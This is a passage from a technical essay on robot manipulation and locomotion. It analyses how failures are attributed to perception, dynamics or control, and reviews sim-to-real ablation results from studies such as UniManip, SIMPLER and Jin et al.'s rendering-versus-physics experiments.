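*UniManip* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a vision-language model plans the steps of a household task and separate modules locate objects, choose grasps and plan movements. The main robot was a Galaxea A1 arm with a two-finger gripper and one depth camera on its wrist. The researchers sorted the robot's initial failures, before any recovery attempt, by stage. The system succeeded in 60% of trials. The last column below applies the categories used here.

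| Stage | Share of trials | Explanation by Liu and colleagues | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp failure | 16% | Mainly noisy depth readings, especially on clear or shiny objects | Perception in most cases |
| Motion error | 10% | Often a mobile base that stopped in a poor position, leaving the target out of the arm's reach | Unclear |
| Grasp collision | 5% | Fingers that touched neighbouring objects | Decision or perception |
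| Wrong object | 5% | Similar objects close together, or an ambiguous description | Mostly perception |
| Placement error | 4% | Objects that toppled on release | Dynamics |

The perception share isn't listed separately, but the explanations allow a rough estimate. If noisy depth readings caused more than half of the grasp failures, and all the wrong-object errors count as perception, perception failures occurred in 13% to 21% of trials, or between a third and just over half of all failures. The share could be higher if some of the collisions happened because the camera couldn't see part of an obstacle.

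The motion errors are harder to classify than their name suggests. A base that stops too far from a table may have estimated the distance wrongly, which is a perception failure. It may have rolled a different distance than its controller predicted, which is a dynamics failure. Or it may have stopped exactly where the software told it to, but the software chose a distance that didn't suit the arm.

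Liu and colleagues also don't give the sample size for the breakdown, which they describe both as covering the hardest tasks and as covering all evaluation trials. In their separate test, a mobile robot made 80 attempts to fetch an object, and the published rates imply 17 failures, 12 while grasping and 5 while placing. Grasping was the most common point of failure there too. But a failure to reach an object because the robot's base parked badly could count as a failed grasp in this test and as a motion error in the other breakdown.

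In another test, adding a module that detects failures and tries again raised the system's success rate from 51% to 80% over 90 trials, which removed about three-fifths of the failures. Like the resets in the simulated benchmarks, these retries don't isolate one cause of failure, because the robot can take a new picture before it tries again.

Huang, Seita and Bıyık (2026), in *Beyond the End-Effector*, studied tasks in which a robot uses its forearm or wrist while its hand is busy, such as closing a cabinet while holding a plate. They used a seven-joint xArm 7 and two fixed depth cameras. In 80 trials, half with a restriction on the hand, their method failed 19 times.

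The team separated planning failures from movement failures, and counted the planning failures from the software's logs. In the sessions with a restriction on the hand, the planner found a complete plan in 69 of 74 attempts. The robot failed in nine of the 40 trials in that setting, so if the logs are complete, at least four of those failures happened after the planner had found a plan.

Huang and colleagues describe two causes for the failures during movement but don't count how many failures each caused. In some, the vision software located the target in the wrong place, most often on shiny or transparent surfaces such as a steel tap. In others, the arm pressed too hard or too lightly and slipped, most visibly when it had to lift the handle of a coffee machine. The software took one picture at the start, never corrected the contact during the movement, and ignored force in its plans. The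 slips are therefore dynamics failures, provided that the target was where the software had located it.

The paper gives failure counts for some comparison runs. In one, a simple arc replaced the learned movement for the coffee machine, and the robot failed six times out of ten. In five of these failures, the arm pushed into the handle or slipped off it, and in the sixth, the software had misaligned the arc with the scene. Only the sixth is clearly a perception failure. The other five may be better labelled decision failures than dynamics failures, because the real handle doesn't follow a circular arc, so the planned path was wrong.

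### What a single learned model leaves out of the record

Causes of failure are harder to identify in vision-language-action models, which use one neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compared three such models and one simpler learned policy on ALOHA Mobile, a robot with two arms and three cameras. The tasks included wiping a dish and unzipping a bag, with 50 trials planned for each combination of task, model and setting. Some reported success rates, such as 87%, aren't possible with 50 trials, so the exact counts are uncertain.

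The researchers describe four common failures: poor grasps, letting go at the wrong time, following the wrong instruction, and drifting off course during long tasks. They don't count how often each occurs, and they draw on both simulated and physical trials.

When the team moved objects to new positions in physical tests, two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, brought the gripper close to the right place about 80% of the time but usually failed to grasp the object. In a task that involved putting a sponge in a pot, they missed the sponge by less than a centimetre, and their success rates were 11% and 12%. If they also got close about 80% of the time on that task, roughly three-quarters of their failures there occurred in the last centimetre or so.

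Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor grasps mainly to drifting visual estimates and noisy depth readings. But they list the models' inputs only as three cameras and the robot's joint readings, without saying whether these included depth maps. If the models didn't receive depth maps, noise in them couldn't have caused the poor grasps. They also acknowledge that several symptoms can occur together and that finding the cause would take better instruments.

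### Why a missed grasp is ambiguous

Suppose a robot has to pick up a half-litre bottle of water 65 millimetres wide. Its two fingers open to 80 millimetres, so a centred gripper has 7.5 millimetres to spare on each side. If the software's estimate of the bottle's position is 10 millimetres too far to the left, one finger comes down on top of the bottle. If the error is only 5 millimetres, both fingers fit around the bottle, but one touches it first. The bottle may then slide into the middle of the grip, or it may fall over.

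The grasp can also fail with perfect positions. Two fingers can lift an object of mass m only if

2μN ≥ mg

where N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The bottle weighs about 4.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 10 newtons, μ must be at least 0.25. A wet bottle with a μ of 0.2 slips out.

Compliance, meaning how far the object or the gripper gives way under force, can cause the same slip. Suppose the robot closes its fingers to 60 millimetres, which should produce 10 newtons of grip force. If the bottle's thin wall pushes back with only 1 newton per millimetre of squeeze, 5 millimetres of squeeze produces only 5 newtons. Holding the bottle then requires a μ of at least 0.49, so a dry bottle with a μ of 0.4 slips, although it would have held at 10 newtons.

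An error in estimating an object's position can also look like a lack of friction. If the bottle lies on its side and the fingers grip it 30 millimetres from its centre of mass, its weight produces a torque of about 0.15 newton-metres. The bottle may rotate and fall, even though the same grip would have held it at the centre. A video would show a slip, which RoboARC would have classed as an execution failure, but the first error was in the estimate of the bottle's position.

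The *UniManip* results depend heavily on how the grasp failures are labelled. If all the grasp failures and wrong-object errors count as perception errors, perception accounts for 53% of failures, and toppled objects, the clearest dynamics failures, account for 10%. If the grasp failures were due to friction and compliance instead, perception would fall to 13% and dynamics would rise to 50%. Liu and colleagues plausibly blame the depth camera, which has difficulty with clear plastic, but they don't report how far the estimated positions were from the true ones.

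### What measurements would separate the causes?

Motion capture, which tracks markers with several external cameras, can show where the object and the gripper really were. The robot's log should already contain the object's estimated position and the position to which the software sent the gripper. Along one direction, the gripper's distance from the object is then

g − p = (g − c) + (c − p̂) + (p̂ − p)

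where p is the object's true position, p̂ the robot's estimate of it, c the commanded position of the gripper and g its actual position. (Here g is no longer gravity.) The first term on the right is the error in the arm's movement. The second is the offset that the planner chose, and the third is the perception error.

Suppose the software estimates that the bottle is 9 millimetres to the right of its true position and aims for the estimated centre, but the arm stops 1 millimetre short. The gripper ends up 8 millimetres off centre, and a finger hits the bottle. The three terms are −1 millimetre for the arm's motion, 0 for the aim and 9 for perception, so the miss clearly came from perception. A vision-language-action model usually has no separate position estimate p̂. Motion capture could still show whether the arm reached its commanded position, but not why the command was bad.

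Motion capture has its own problems. If the robot's software has the wrong position for its camera relative to its arm, the third term will be large even though the camera works well. Markers can also change the result. A marker on a clear bottle gives the depth camera an opaque patch to measure, which may remove the error the researchers wanted to study.

Researchers can't separate friction from compliance using position data alone; they need force sensors in the fingers or wrist, or tactile pads that record where and how hard the fingers touch the object.

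| Record | Wrong position | Too little friction | Unexpected compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Gripper off centre before contact | Gripper centred, then the object slides | Gripper centred, and the object or fingers deform |
| Force sensors | A push on the wrist before the fingers close, or one finger loaded first | Planned grip force reached, but the object still slips | Grip force lower than planned |
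| Tactile pads | Contact near the edge of a pad from the start | Contact starts in the middle and slides | Contact in the middle, but with low pressure |

Liu and colleagues list tactile sensing as future work, as do Huang and colleagues, so both groups explain slips and missed grasps mostly from what they could see and from the robots' logs.

A position error measured in a failed attempt may not have caused the failure. In another comparison, Huang and colleagues had the robot repeat a recorded human movement at the coffee machine, after software had aligned the recording with the scene. The recording and the scene still differed by 7.1 to 8.1 millimetres. The robot succeeded six times and failed four times, by missing the handle or pushing it. The mismatch varied so little that its size probably can't explain why some attempts failed and others succeeded.

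A simple experiment could show how much position error a grasp tolerates. The researchers would fix the bottle at a known position, shift the gripper's target by 2, 4, 6 and 8 millimetres, and repeat each grasp many times. If nearly all attempts succeed with shifts of up to 6 millimetres and the robot's usual error is 2 millimetres, they should look for another cause of the failures. They would then need to repeat the test with a wet bottle, because the grasp may tolerate much less error when the surface is slippery.

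## Which sim-to-real gap matters when the task turns on motion and contact?

Some robots hardly use cameras. A legged robot can walk using its joint readings and a sensor for tilt and acceleration, and an arm can push a block whose position comes from motion capture. Simulators should reproduce such readings fairly well, so the dynamics gap should matter more than the perception gap. Experiments on real hardware mostly support this, but in one, training without sensor noise hurt performance about as much as training without the most valuable dynamics correction.

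### Sources of dynamics error

Friction is hard to measure. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) chose friction values for simulated objects by looking up typical figures for the materials and checking whether the motion looked realistic. If a 0.2-kilogram puck has a friction coefficient of 0.5 on the real table but 0.3 in the simulator, the real table resists its motion with an extra 0.4 newtons, and the puck stops sooner than it does in the simulator.

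Mass is easier to estimate, but design files can leave out cables and electronics. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore expected errors of up to about 20% in the mass properties of ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

Motors don't deliver the commanded torque instantly or exactly. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), a study of the four-legged robot Minitaur, describes a simulator that treated the motors as ideal. The controller worked in simulation, but the real robot often sank to its feet or couldn't lift them. Gears add backlash, the play between their teeth, so when a motor reverses, it turns briefly before the joint moves. Half a degree of play at the shoulder of a 70-centimetre arm lets the hand move about 6 millimetres. None of the experiments below isolates backlash.

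Latency belongs partly to each gap. In Minitaur, it was 3 milliseconds in the motor controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds in the walking controller. A joint turning at 12 radians per second, the maximum for ANYmal, moves about 10 degrees in 15 milliseconds. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) describes training with similar command delays, 5 to 25 milliseconds at first and 15 to 40 later.

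Aerodynamic forces are another source of error for drones. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues found these forces difficult to derive from basic physics, so they fitted a model to measurements from real flights. They also modelled the battery, because the same motor command produces different propeller speeds at different voltages.

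Contact is difficult because forces change abruptly when two things touch, and small details of shape can matter. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), an OpenAI study of a robot hand that turns a block, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. A robot's past joint readings may also give no warning of a sudden contact, so the same readings and command can lead to different next states (Yao, Chang and Chen, *World Translation*, 2026).

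### What an ablation on hardware measures

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method, retrain the policy and measure how much worse it performs. For sim-to-real transfer, that part might be an actuator model, a latency model, simulated sensor noise or domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's parameters so that the policy has to cope with many versions of the world. An ablation is roughly the reverse of oracle substitution, because the researchers stop preparing the policy for an error instead of removing the error from the finished system.

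*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes a Fetch robot arm that had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target. The researchers varied 95 parameters in training, and the policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. They then trained other policies with one group of parameters held fixed. The table compares their results with those from other robots.

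| Experiment | Correction removed | Performance lost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm, pushing (2017) | Varying time between actions | 60 points (89% to 29% success) |
| Fetch arm, pushing | Sensor noise | 64 points (89% to 25%) |
| Fetch arm, pushing | Varying puck friction | 41 points (89% to 48%) |
| Fetch arm, pushing | Varying mass of the arm's links | 25 points (89% to 64%) |
| OpenAI hand with motion capture (2018) | Varying physics | Median of 13 turns in a row falls to 2 |
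| OpenAI hand with motion capture | Added effects that the simulator lacked | 13 turns to 2 |
| OpenAI hand with motion capture | Sensor noise | 13 turns to 8.5 |
| OpenAI hand with cameras | Sensor noise | 11.5 turns to 3.5 |
| ANYmal, walking (2019) | Learned actuator model | Falls before completing one step |
| Sawyer arm, reaching (2020) | Random forces | 67 points (86% to 19%) |
| Sawyer arm, reaching | Domain randomization | 43 points (62% to 19%) |
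| Go2 with a loose load (2026) | World Translation | Turning error rises from 0.18 to 0.25 radians per second |
| Go2 with a loose load | Domain randomization | None: error falls from 0.33 to 0.25 |

The four losses on the Fetch arm add up to 190 percentage points, more than the full method's 89% success rate, so they can't be shares of failures. The policy seems to need several of the corrections at once, so removing any one causes failures that the others can't prevent.

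An ablation measures how much a remedy helps, not how often the failure it addresses occurs. Without its learned actuator model, ANYmal falls at once. The finished robot has that model, so most of its remaining falls might be due to wet leaves or a faulty sensor. Someone would have to examine those falls to find out. A remedy can also look ineffective even though the error it targets is common, for example because the researchers chose a poor range for it or because another correction already compensates for the error.

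The value of a remedy also depends on the rest of the system. Removing simulated sensor noise from training hurt the OpenAI hand's performance much more when it used cameras, whose estimates of the block's position differed from motion capture by about 9 millimetres on average. With motion capture, which is rated to about 0.02 millimetres, performance fell from 13 turns to 8.5. That drop may be due to chance, because each policy had only ten trials and individual results for the full method ranged from 1 to 50 turns.

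The Fetch arm is the exception. It used the same make of motion capture to track the puck, yet removing sensor noise from training lowered performance by 64 points. The paper concludes that coping with sensor noise is important. That may be right, since the policy also received joint readings and velocities, which can be noisy. But noise in training can also stop a policy from relying on fine details of the simulated motion that are wrong in reality. If that happened here, the noise was partly compensating for dynamics error. The result also comes from only 12 trials.

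Small variations in latency had a surprisingly large effect on the Fetch arm. Each action lasted 40 milliseconds plus a random extra that averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode, and removing that variation lowered performance by 60 points.

### Why random forces can work as well as random parameters

Valassakis and colleagues compared methods of dealing with dynamics errors on three tasks, using a seven-joint Sawyer arm that received 10 commands a second:

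- In reaching, the arm had six seconds to bring its tip within 1 centimetre of a target.
- In pushing, it had eight seconds to push a puck to within 3 centimetres of a target.
- In sliding, it had six seconds to tilt a cardboard plate so that a puck slid to within 2.3 centimetres of a target.

A run counted as a success only if the arm or puck stayed within that distance for the last half second. Marker tags gave the puck's position, so the policies did not have to process raw images.

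The team trained policies with no randomization, with domain randomization, with random forces, and with random forces plus sensor noise and delay. For each setting, one policy used only the current observation and another also used a memory of earlier observations and actions. Two further methods tried to infer the dynamics during the task. UPOSI estimates the simulator parameters that best match the robot's recent motion. EPI first makes a few exploratory movements and summarises the response in a short numerical code. The plan for each of the ten variants was seven real runs per target, with three targets each for reaching and pushing and one for sliding. UPOSI was too dangerous to test on pushing, so the total was 469 runs.

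The table gives success rates in simulation and on the real arm. The first four rows are for policies without memory.

| Training method | Reaching, simulated / real | Pushing, simulated / real | Sliding, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
| Domain randomization | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 40% / 0% |
| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 78% / 14% |
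| Random forces, noise and delay | 99% / 71% | 64% / 38% | 56% / 0% |
| UPOSI | 0% / 0% | 0% / not run | 22% / 0% |
| EPI | 97% / 5% | 34% / 38% | 0% / 0% |

The policies trained with random forces had the highest success rates on all three tasks. It may seem odd that they could cope with wrong friction or mass when neither had varied in training. The equation of motion explains why. In simplified form, the simulator computes

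M(q) · a + c(q, v) = τ + contact forces + f

where q, v and a are the positions, velocities and accelerations of the joints and objects, M describes their masses, c covers gravity and other effects of position and speed, τ is the motor torque, and f is the random force. If the simulator has the wrong mass, friction or motor strength, its acceleration is wrong. For any such error at a given moment, some value of f would give the right acceleration. In the puck example, a force of 0.4 newtons against the motion makes up for the missing friction.

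The random force f doesn't match friction exactly over time, because friction always opposes motion, while f averages zero and changes at every step. Training with random forces therefore can't teach a policy how rough the table is. It does let the policy practice recovering from many states it would otherwise rarely meet, such as a puck that has stopped short. The arm can make 80 corrections during an eight-second push, but in sliding, a puck that picks up too much speed may leave the plate before the arm can correct the error. The policy trained with random forces succeeded at sliding in only one of seven runs and dropped the puck in four.

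One advantage of random forces is that they take less time to tune. The team set 7 to 13 force ranges within a few hours, but needed several days to tune the 31 to 67 parameters for domain randomization. More tuning might have closed the gap. The policy trained with domain randomization pushed the puck successfully in only 55% of simulated runs, so its poor result on the real arm partly reflects a failure to learn the task. In reaching, the difference between 18 and 13 successes in 21 runs could be due to chance. Valassakis and colleagues see no strong overall winner and claim only that random forces did no worse.

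*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that random pushes in training can make a two-legged robot more robust in reality, but that their size and duration are hard to choose. These pushes were mostly short, whereas the random forces on the Sawyer arm changed at every step.

With domain randomization, the policy that used memory to adapt online reached the target in 14% of real runs, compared with 62% for the policy without memory. Memory helped in the two older studies. The Fetch arm succeeded in 89% of trials with memory and 67% without it, and the OpenAI hand managed a median of 13 turns with memory and 3.5 without it. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their policy with memory did worse because the runs were too short for it to learn much about the dynamics, or because it needed more tuning.

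They also point out that different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion. For example, a heavier puck and a rougher table both increase the force needed to push it. This complicates attribution as well as control, because an engineer who sees the puck stop short can tell that the dynamics are wrong but may not be able to tell which parameter is responsible. The success of random forces doesn't identify the parameter either, because the same remedy works for many errors.

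### Learned actuator models

Hwangbo and colleagues took the opposite approach and corrected one source of error. Each of ANYmal's 12 joints has a spring between the motor and the leg, along with several layers of control software, and the team found this combination nearly impossible to model accurately with equations. They recorded the joints for less than four minutes while the legs made stepping motions. They then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its current speed and position error and the values of both 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. In the simulator, this network replaced the motor model, and standard physics was used for the rest of the body.

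The robot's joints can produce up to 40 newton-metres of torque. On data from walking, the network's torque error was about 1 newton-metre, compared with 5.7 for a model that assumed ideal motors. Policies trained with the ideal model, or with a conventional model that the team had tuned for more than a week, couldn't take a single step on the real robot without falling. The legs shook violently, probably because the models didn't account properly for delays. With a policy trained using the network, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure.

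This is strong evidence that actuator errors were enough to make ANYmal fall. It doesn't show that errors in mass were harmless, because all the policies had trained on 30 versions of the robot with different masses. That training may have helped the same policies keep working later, after the robot gained about 2 kilograms and a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

Researchers still run into the same problem with newer simulators. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports significant difficulty transferring a policy to a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, before a learned actuator model was added. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) describes its simulator's built-in actuators as efficient but unrealistic, so the researchers trained with them first and then continued with a delayed motor model.

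*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers used a spring to change how one joint of a real Unitree Go2 behaved, then learned a correction for that joint alone. The corrected simulator matched the altered robot much better, and further training in it was effective. Because the researchers had introduced the error, they knew its cause, which is rarely possible with a failure in the field.

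How much an actuator correction helps also depends on the task. In *No More Blind Spots* (2025), varying the motors' torque efficiency during training was particularly helpful when a two-legged robot had to step up half a metre, because the knee motor could reach its limit. On flat ground, where the motor presumably has torque to spare, an ablation might show that the same correction helps very little.

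### Do Swift's tests separate perception from dynamics?

Swift, the drone built by Kaufmann and colleagues, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It estimates its position from a camera and motion sensors, and a learned policy turns that estimate into commands. The team corrected the simulator's perception and its dynamics separately, using about 50 seconds of real flight.

During those flights, motion capture recorded the drone's actual position. The team modeled perception error from the differences between these recordings and the drone's own estimates, and dynamics error from the differences between real and simulated acceleration. The perception model generates a different plausible drift each time because those errors were partly random. Dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so the dynamics model predicts each one from the five most similar moments in the recorded data.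 The team then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

The Swift drone-racing study tested the effects of each gap using all four combinations of simple or realistic aerodynamics and exact or noisy position estimates. Swift completed the track in all four conditions. Three comparison methods, including one that used domain randomization, completed it with simple aerodynamics and exact estimates but could not finish a lap in any other condition.

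These tests separate the two gaps, but only in simulation. Either gap alone made the comparison methods fail completely, so the tests can't show which gap was worse. They also don't measure how much each of Swift's corrections helped on the real track. Measuring that would require training one policy without the perception correction and another without the dynamics correction, then flying both on that track.

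In the flights that supplied the data, the policy had neither correction but received the drone's true position from motion capture, and it completed three full runs. Once the simulator had its fitted aerodynamic model, the remaining dynamics error apparently didn't prevent the drone from flying the track. But three runs are too few to estimate how often the drone would have crashed.

Swift's losses also show that we can't infer the causes of the remaining failures from how much a correction helped. Of its 10 losses, four came after a collision with the opponent, four after a collision with a gate, and two because the drone was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so neither correction could have taught it to avoid one. The gate collisions could have started with a bad position estimate or an unexpected movement, and the published race results don't show which.

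### World Translation and other recent tests

Many newer studies report how well a policy transfers without isolating the cause. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) describes a method that more than halved a small drone's tracking error compared with earlier learned policies. But the method combined measured physical parameters and selective randomization with changes to the policy's inputs and training, so the whole improvement can't be credited to better modeling of dynamics.

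*ASTER* (2026) compares simulated and real flights of a drone with a hanging load. One loop took 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 in reality, which is 37% longer. Two loops took 2.87 and 3.14 seconds, a difference of only 9%. The real drone took about 0.3 seconds longer in both cases. A delay near the start would explain this better than a constant error in drag, which should have added more time to the longer flight, but this is a guess from only two comparisons.

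Yao and colleagues compared different corrections on a real Go2 robot carrying a box with a ball rolling freely inside. The robot had no sensor for the ball, so a model that predicts the next state from past readings can only average over the possibilities, such as the ball being about to hit the left wall or the right.

A simulator tracks its own ball but gets some of the physics wrong. World Translation combines the simulator with real data. After each simulator step, a neural network compresses the change into a code that reflects hidden causes such as the ball's push. A second network converts this code into its real-world equivalent, and a third uses the converted code to predict where the real robot would have ended up. The networks learn from separate collections of simulated and real movements, so researchers don't have to reproduce the same collision in both. The method can't add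 an effect that the simulator lacks entirely.

After training with 20 minutes of real data, the robot followed a recorded series of turning commands with an error of 0.18 radians per second, compared with 0.25 for the original policy. It also used less power, 22 watts instead of 28. Domain randomization increased the error to 0.33, and Yao and colleagues say it made the robot too cautious.

The comparison may have been unfair to domain randomization. Training varied the robot's mass from 1 kilogram below normal to 3 kilograms above, but the ball in the simulated version of the task weighed 5 kilograms. If the real ball weighed the same, the load was outside the training range. Unlike domain randomization, World Translation also had real data to learn from.

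The improvement with World Translation can't be attributed entirely to better dynamics, either. The networks learned from the robot's sensor readings before and after each step, not from its true state, so they would have corrected for a consistent error in the tilt sensor as well as for the motors and the ball.

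## Which sim-to-real gap matters for robots that act from cameras?

A robot that acts from camera images faces both a visual gap, because real images look different from simulated ones, and a dynamics gap, because the real arm responds differently to the same command. Several recent papers on manipulation (handling objects with an arm or hand) describe the visual gap as the main problem, and experiments that change one gap at a time partly support them. But camera and table positions can matter more than colours and lighting, and errors in the simulated physics do more harm when the robot has to hold or strike something.

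### How errors arise in the image and in the arm

Simulators usually simplify the calculation of how light reaches the camera. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) identifies missing shadows and missing highlights as two simplifications that affect vision-language-action models. Highlights are bright reflections that help a model judge an object's shape. *PhyVisGen* (2026) compares simulated images with real camera images of the same scene. Images from Isaac Sim, a widely used simulator, scored 16.4 decibels on a standard similarity measure, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15% of the brightness range. This score doesn't measure whether a policy would act differently on the simulated and real images.

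The effect of calibration errors on grasping is easier to calculate. If the camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, an object 80 centimetres away appears 14 millimetres from its true position. That is more than the 7.5 millimetres the gripper had to spare on each side in the earlier water-bottle example. Delays have a similar effect, because if the robot acts on an image that is 50 milliseconds old, a hand moving at 0.3 metres per second has travelled 15 millimetres since the image was taken.

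Depth cameras have trouble with clear plastic, which lets their light through, and polished metal, which reflects it away. They may return no reading, or the distance to something behind the object. *RealD²iff* (2025) argues that the noise researchers add to simulated depth images doesn't reproduce these patterns. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging over a bottle's pixels removes most of it, but averaging can't restore a missing side of the bottle.

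The control gap arises after the policy has chosen an action. The policy often outputs a target position, and a motor controller pulls each joint towards it like a damped spring. Suppose the arm's weight puts 5 newton-metres of torque on a joint whose stiffness is 200 newton-metres per radian. The joint sags by 0.025 radians, which lowers a hand half a metre from the joint by about 12 millimetres. If the simulated joint is twice as stiff, the simulated hand drops by about 6 millimetres. A policy that keeps receiving images of the hand and the object may correct the difference, but one that acts from a single image taken at the start can't.

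### SIMPLER's separate tests of appearance and control

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual transfer experiment in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They took policies trained on real-robot data, tested them in simulated environments called SIMPLER, and compared the results with real trials.

The researchers replayed recorded commands on the simulated arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until it moved like the real one. Fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements in this way is called system identification. Before the adjustment, the simulated arm missed the drink can when it replayed the commands from a successful grasp. To match appearance, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects, and adjusted the arm's colours.

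They mainly wanted the simulator to rank policies correctly. For each pair of policies the simulator ranked in the wrong order, they took the difference between the two real success rates. They then averaged each policy's largest difference over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

| Simulator setting | Task | Ranking error | Average difference from real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted control | Picking up a can | 0.031 | Not given |
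| Control less accurate | Picking up a can | 0.070 | Not given |
| Control least accurate | Picking up a can | 0.100 | Not given |
| No visual matching | Drawers | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Real background only | Drawers | 0.087 | 20 points |
| Real background and drawer texture | Drawers | 0.142 | 25 points |
| Drawer and robot textures only | Drawers | 0.087 | 33 points |
| Background, drawer and robot | Drawers | 0.050 | 14 points |

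Both kinds of matching improved agreement with reality, but partial visual matching sometimes made it worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the policies perform badly when parts of a scene look mismatched.

The improvement in the drawer ranking is weak evidence that visual matching helped, because it comes from one pair of policies on one task. In real trials of closing a drawer, RT-1 succeeded 93% of the time and RT-1-X 74%. In the unmatched simulator, RT-1-X led by 74% to 70%, a difference of probably one run out of 27. With visual matching, the average difference between simulated and real success rates was 14 points instead of 27, which is better evidence that it helped.

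The table can't show which gap is larger, because its two halves use different tasks and different sets of policies. There is also no common scale for comparing an overly stiff joint with a background of the wrong colour.

Li and colleagues also tested errors in the physics of contact. They varied the mass of the empty can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the gripper from 0.25 to 2. The ranking error stayed at 0.031, although success rates changed by up to 15%. A ranking measure doesn't capture errors that affect all policies about equally, so this result supports using rough physics to compare policies but is weaker evidence that rough physics is harmless for training one.

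In their clearest test of appearance, they covered a real robot's arm in patterned gift wrap, which should hardly change how it moves. The success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to zero for Octo-Base, an openly available policy, and from 76% to 52% for RT-1-X. A change in appearance alone can therefore cause complete failure, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the policy.

### More than 10,000 real trials

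The largest direct comparison is *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They trained the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation and tested it on a real two-armed robot with one colour camera. The five tasks were clicking a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls, and picking up two bottles. They ran more than 10,000 real trials to study four factors: random variation in the simulated scenes, rendering quality, physics realism, and further training by reinforcement learning.

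They first varied five features of the training scenes. The table gives real success, averaged over the five tasks.

| Varied in training | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background and table textures | 15% |
| Camera position, by up to 1 cm | 21% |
| Table height, by up to 3 cm | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial variation matters more than variation in appearance, which helps mainly when combined with spatial variation. The order differs between tasks, though. Varying the background helped almost as much as varying the camera position when the robot stacked bowls.

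Such small shifts matter because a policy trained with a fixed table and camera can learn that an object at a certain place in the image always calls for the same arm movement. Suppose the camera looks down at 45 degrees and the real table is 2 centimetres lower than the simulated one. An object at the same place in the image is then 2 centimetres lower and 2 centimetres farther away horizontally. The policy misjudges the position, so this is a perception failure, but more realistic textures or friction in the simulator would not prevent it. Real-world tests that Li and colleagues cite show a similar pattern. One version of RT-1 lost 46 points when the camera was moved and 8 when the lighting was changed.

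Like the ablations on moving robots, these gains measure how much a remedy helps rather than what share of failures a problem causes. For example, the policy trained with all five variations succeeded in 51% of trials in the basic real scene but only 25% when irrelevant objects were present, a larger drop than any other change caused. Yet adding irrelevant objects to training was the least useful remedy on its own.

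### Rendering against physics

Next, Jin and colleagues kept all five variations and changed either the rendering or the physics. The best rendering setting traced light rays in detail, the medium one traced them more coarsely, and the low one didn't trace them. For the physics test, they kept the best rendering but reduced friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 metres per second squared, and made objects bouncier. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of real-world successes.

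| Training simulator | Bell | Cup | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rendering, normal physics | 50% | 41% | 12% | 63% | 24% | 38% |
| Medium rendering | 46% | 23% | 8% | 55% | 19% | 29% |
| Low rendering | 13% | 15% | 0% | 42% | 6% | 15% |
| Distorted physics | 40% | 36% | 3% | 59% | 12% | 31% |

Low-quality rendering reduced success much more than distorted physics on every task, and Jin and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity matters more. They call the benefit of going beyond medium rendering marginal, but it was larger than the effect of distorted physics. Of 1,560 real trials per setting, the robot succeeded in 598 with the best rendering and 453 with medium, a loss of 145 successes compared with 113 for distorted physics.

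The physics test was less severe for grasping than it looks. By the earlier grip formula, 2μN ≥ mg, the force needed to hold an object is proportional to the ratio of gravity to friction. Friction fell 500-fold and gravity about 200-fold, so the required force rose only about 2.5-fold. Changing friction alone would have made simulated grasping far harder. The policy also learned target joint angles from demonstrations, and much of the path to an object is the same whatever the gravity.

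Distorted physics hurt some tasks far more than others, removing 6% of the successes in stacking bowls, 50% in picking up bottles and 77% in the hammer task. The hammer figure is imprecise because it is based on a drop from 30 successes to 7, but it makes sense that a task with a firm grip and a hard impact would suffer most.

Jin and colleagues also took a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further with reinforcement learning in the same plain simulator. Real-world success rose from 5.6% to 33.4%, and success in varied simulated scenes rose from 18% to 53%. Better images or physics can't explain these gains, because the simulator stayed the same. Many of the original failures therefore came from a policy that was weak even in simulation. The difference between simulated and real success grew from about 13 to 20 points, even though the robot succeeded far more often in the real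 world.

### Adapting only perception

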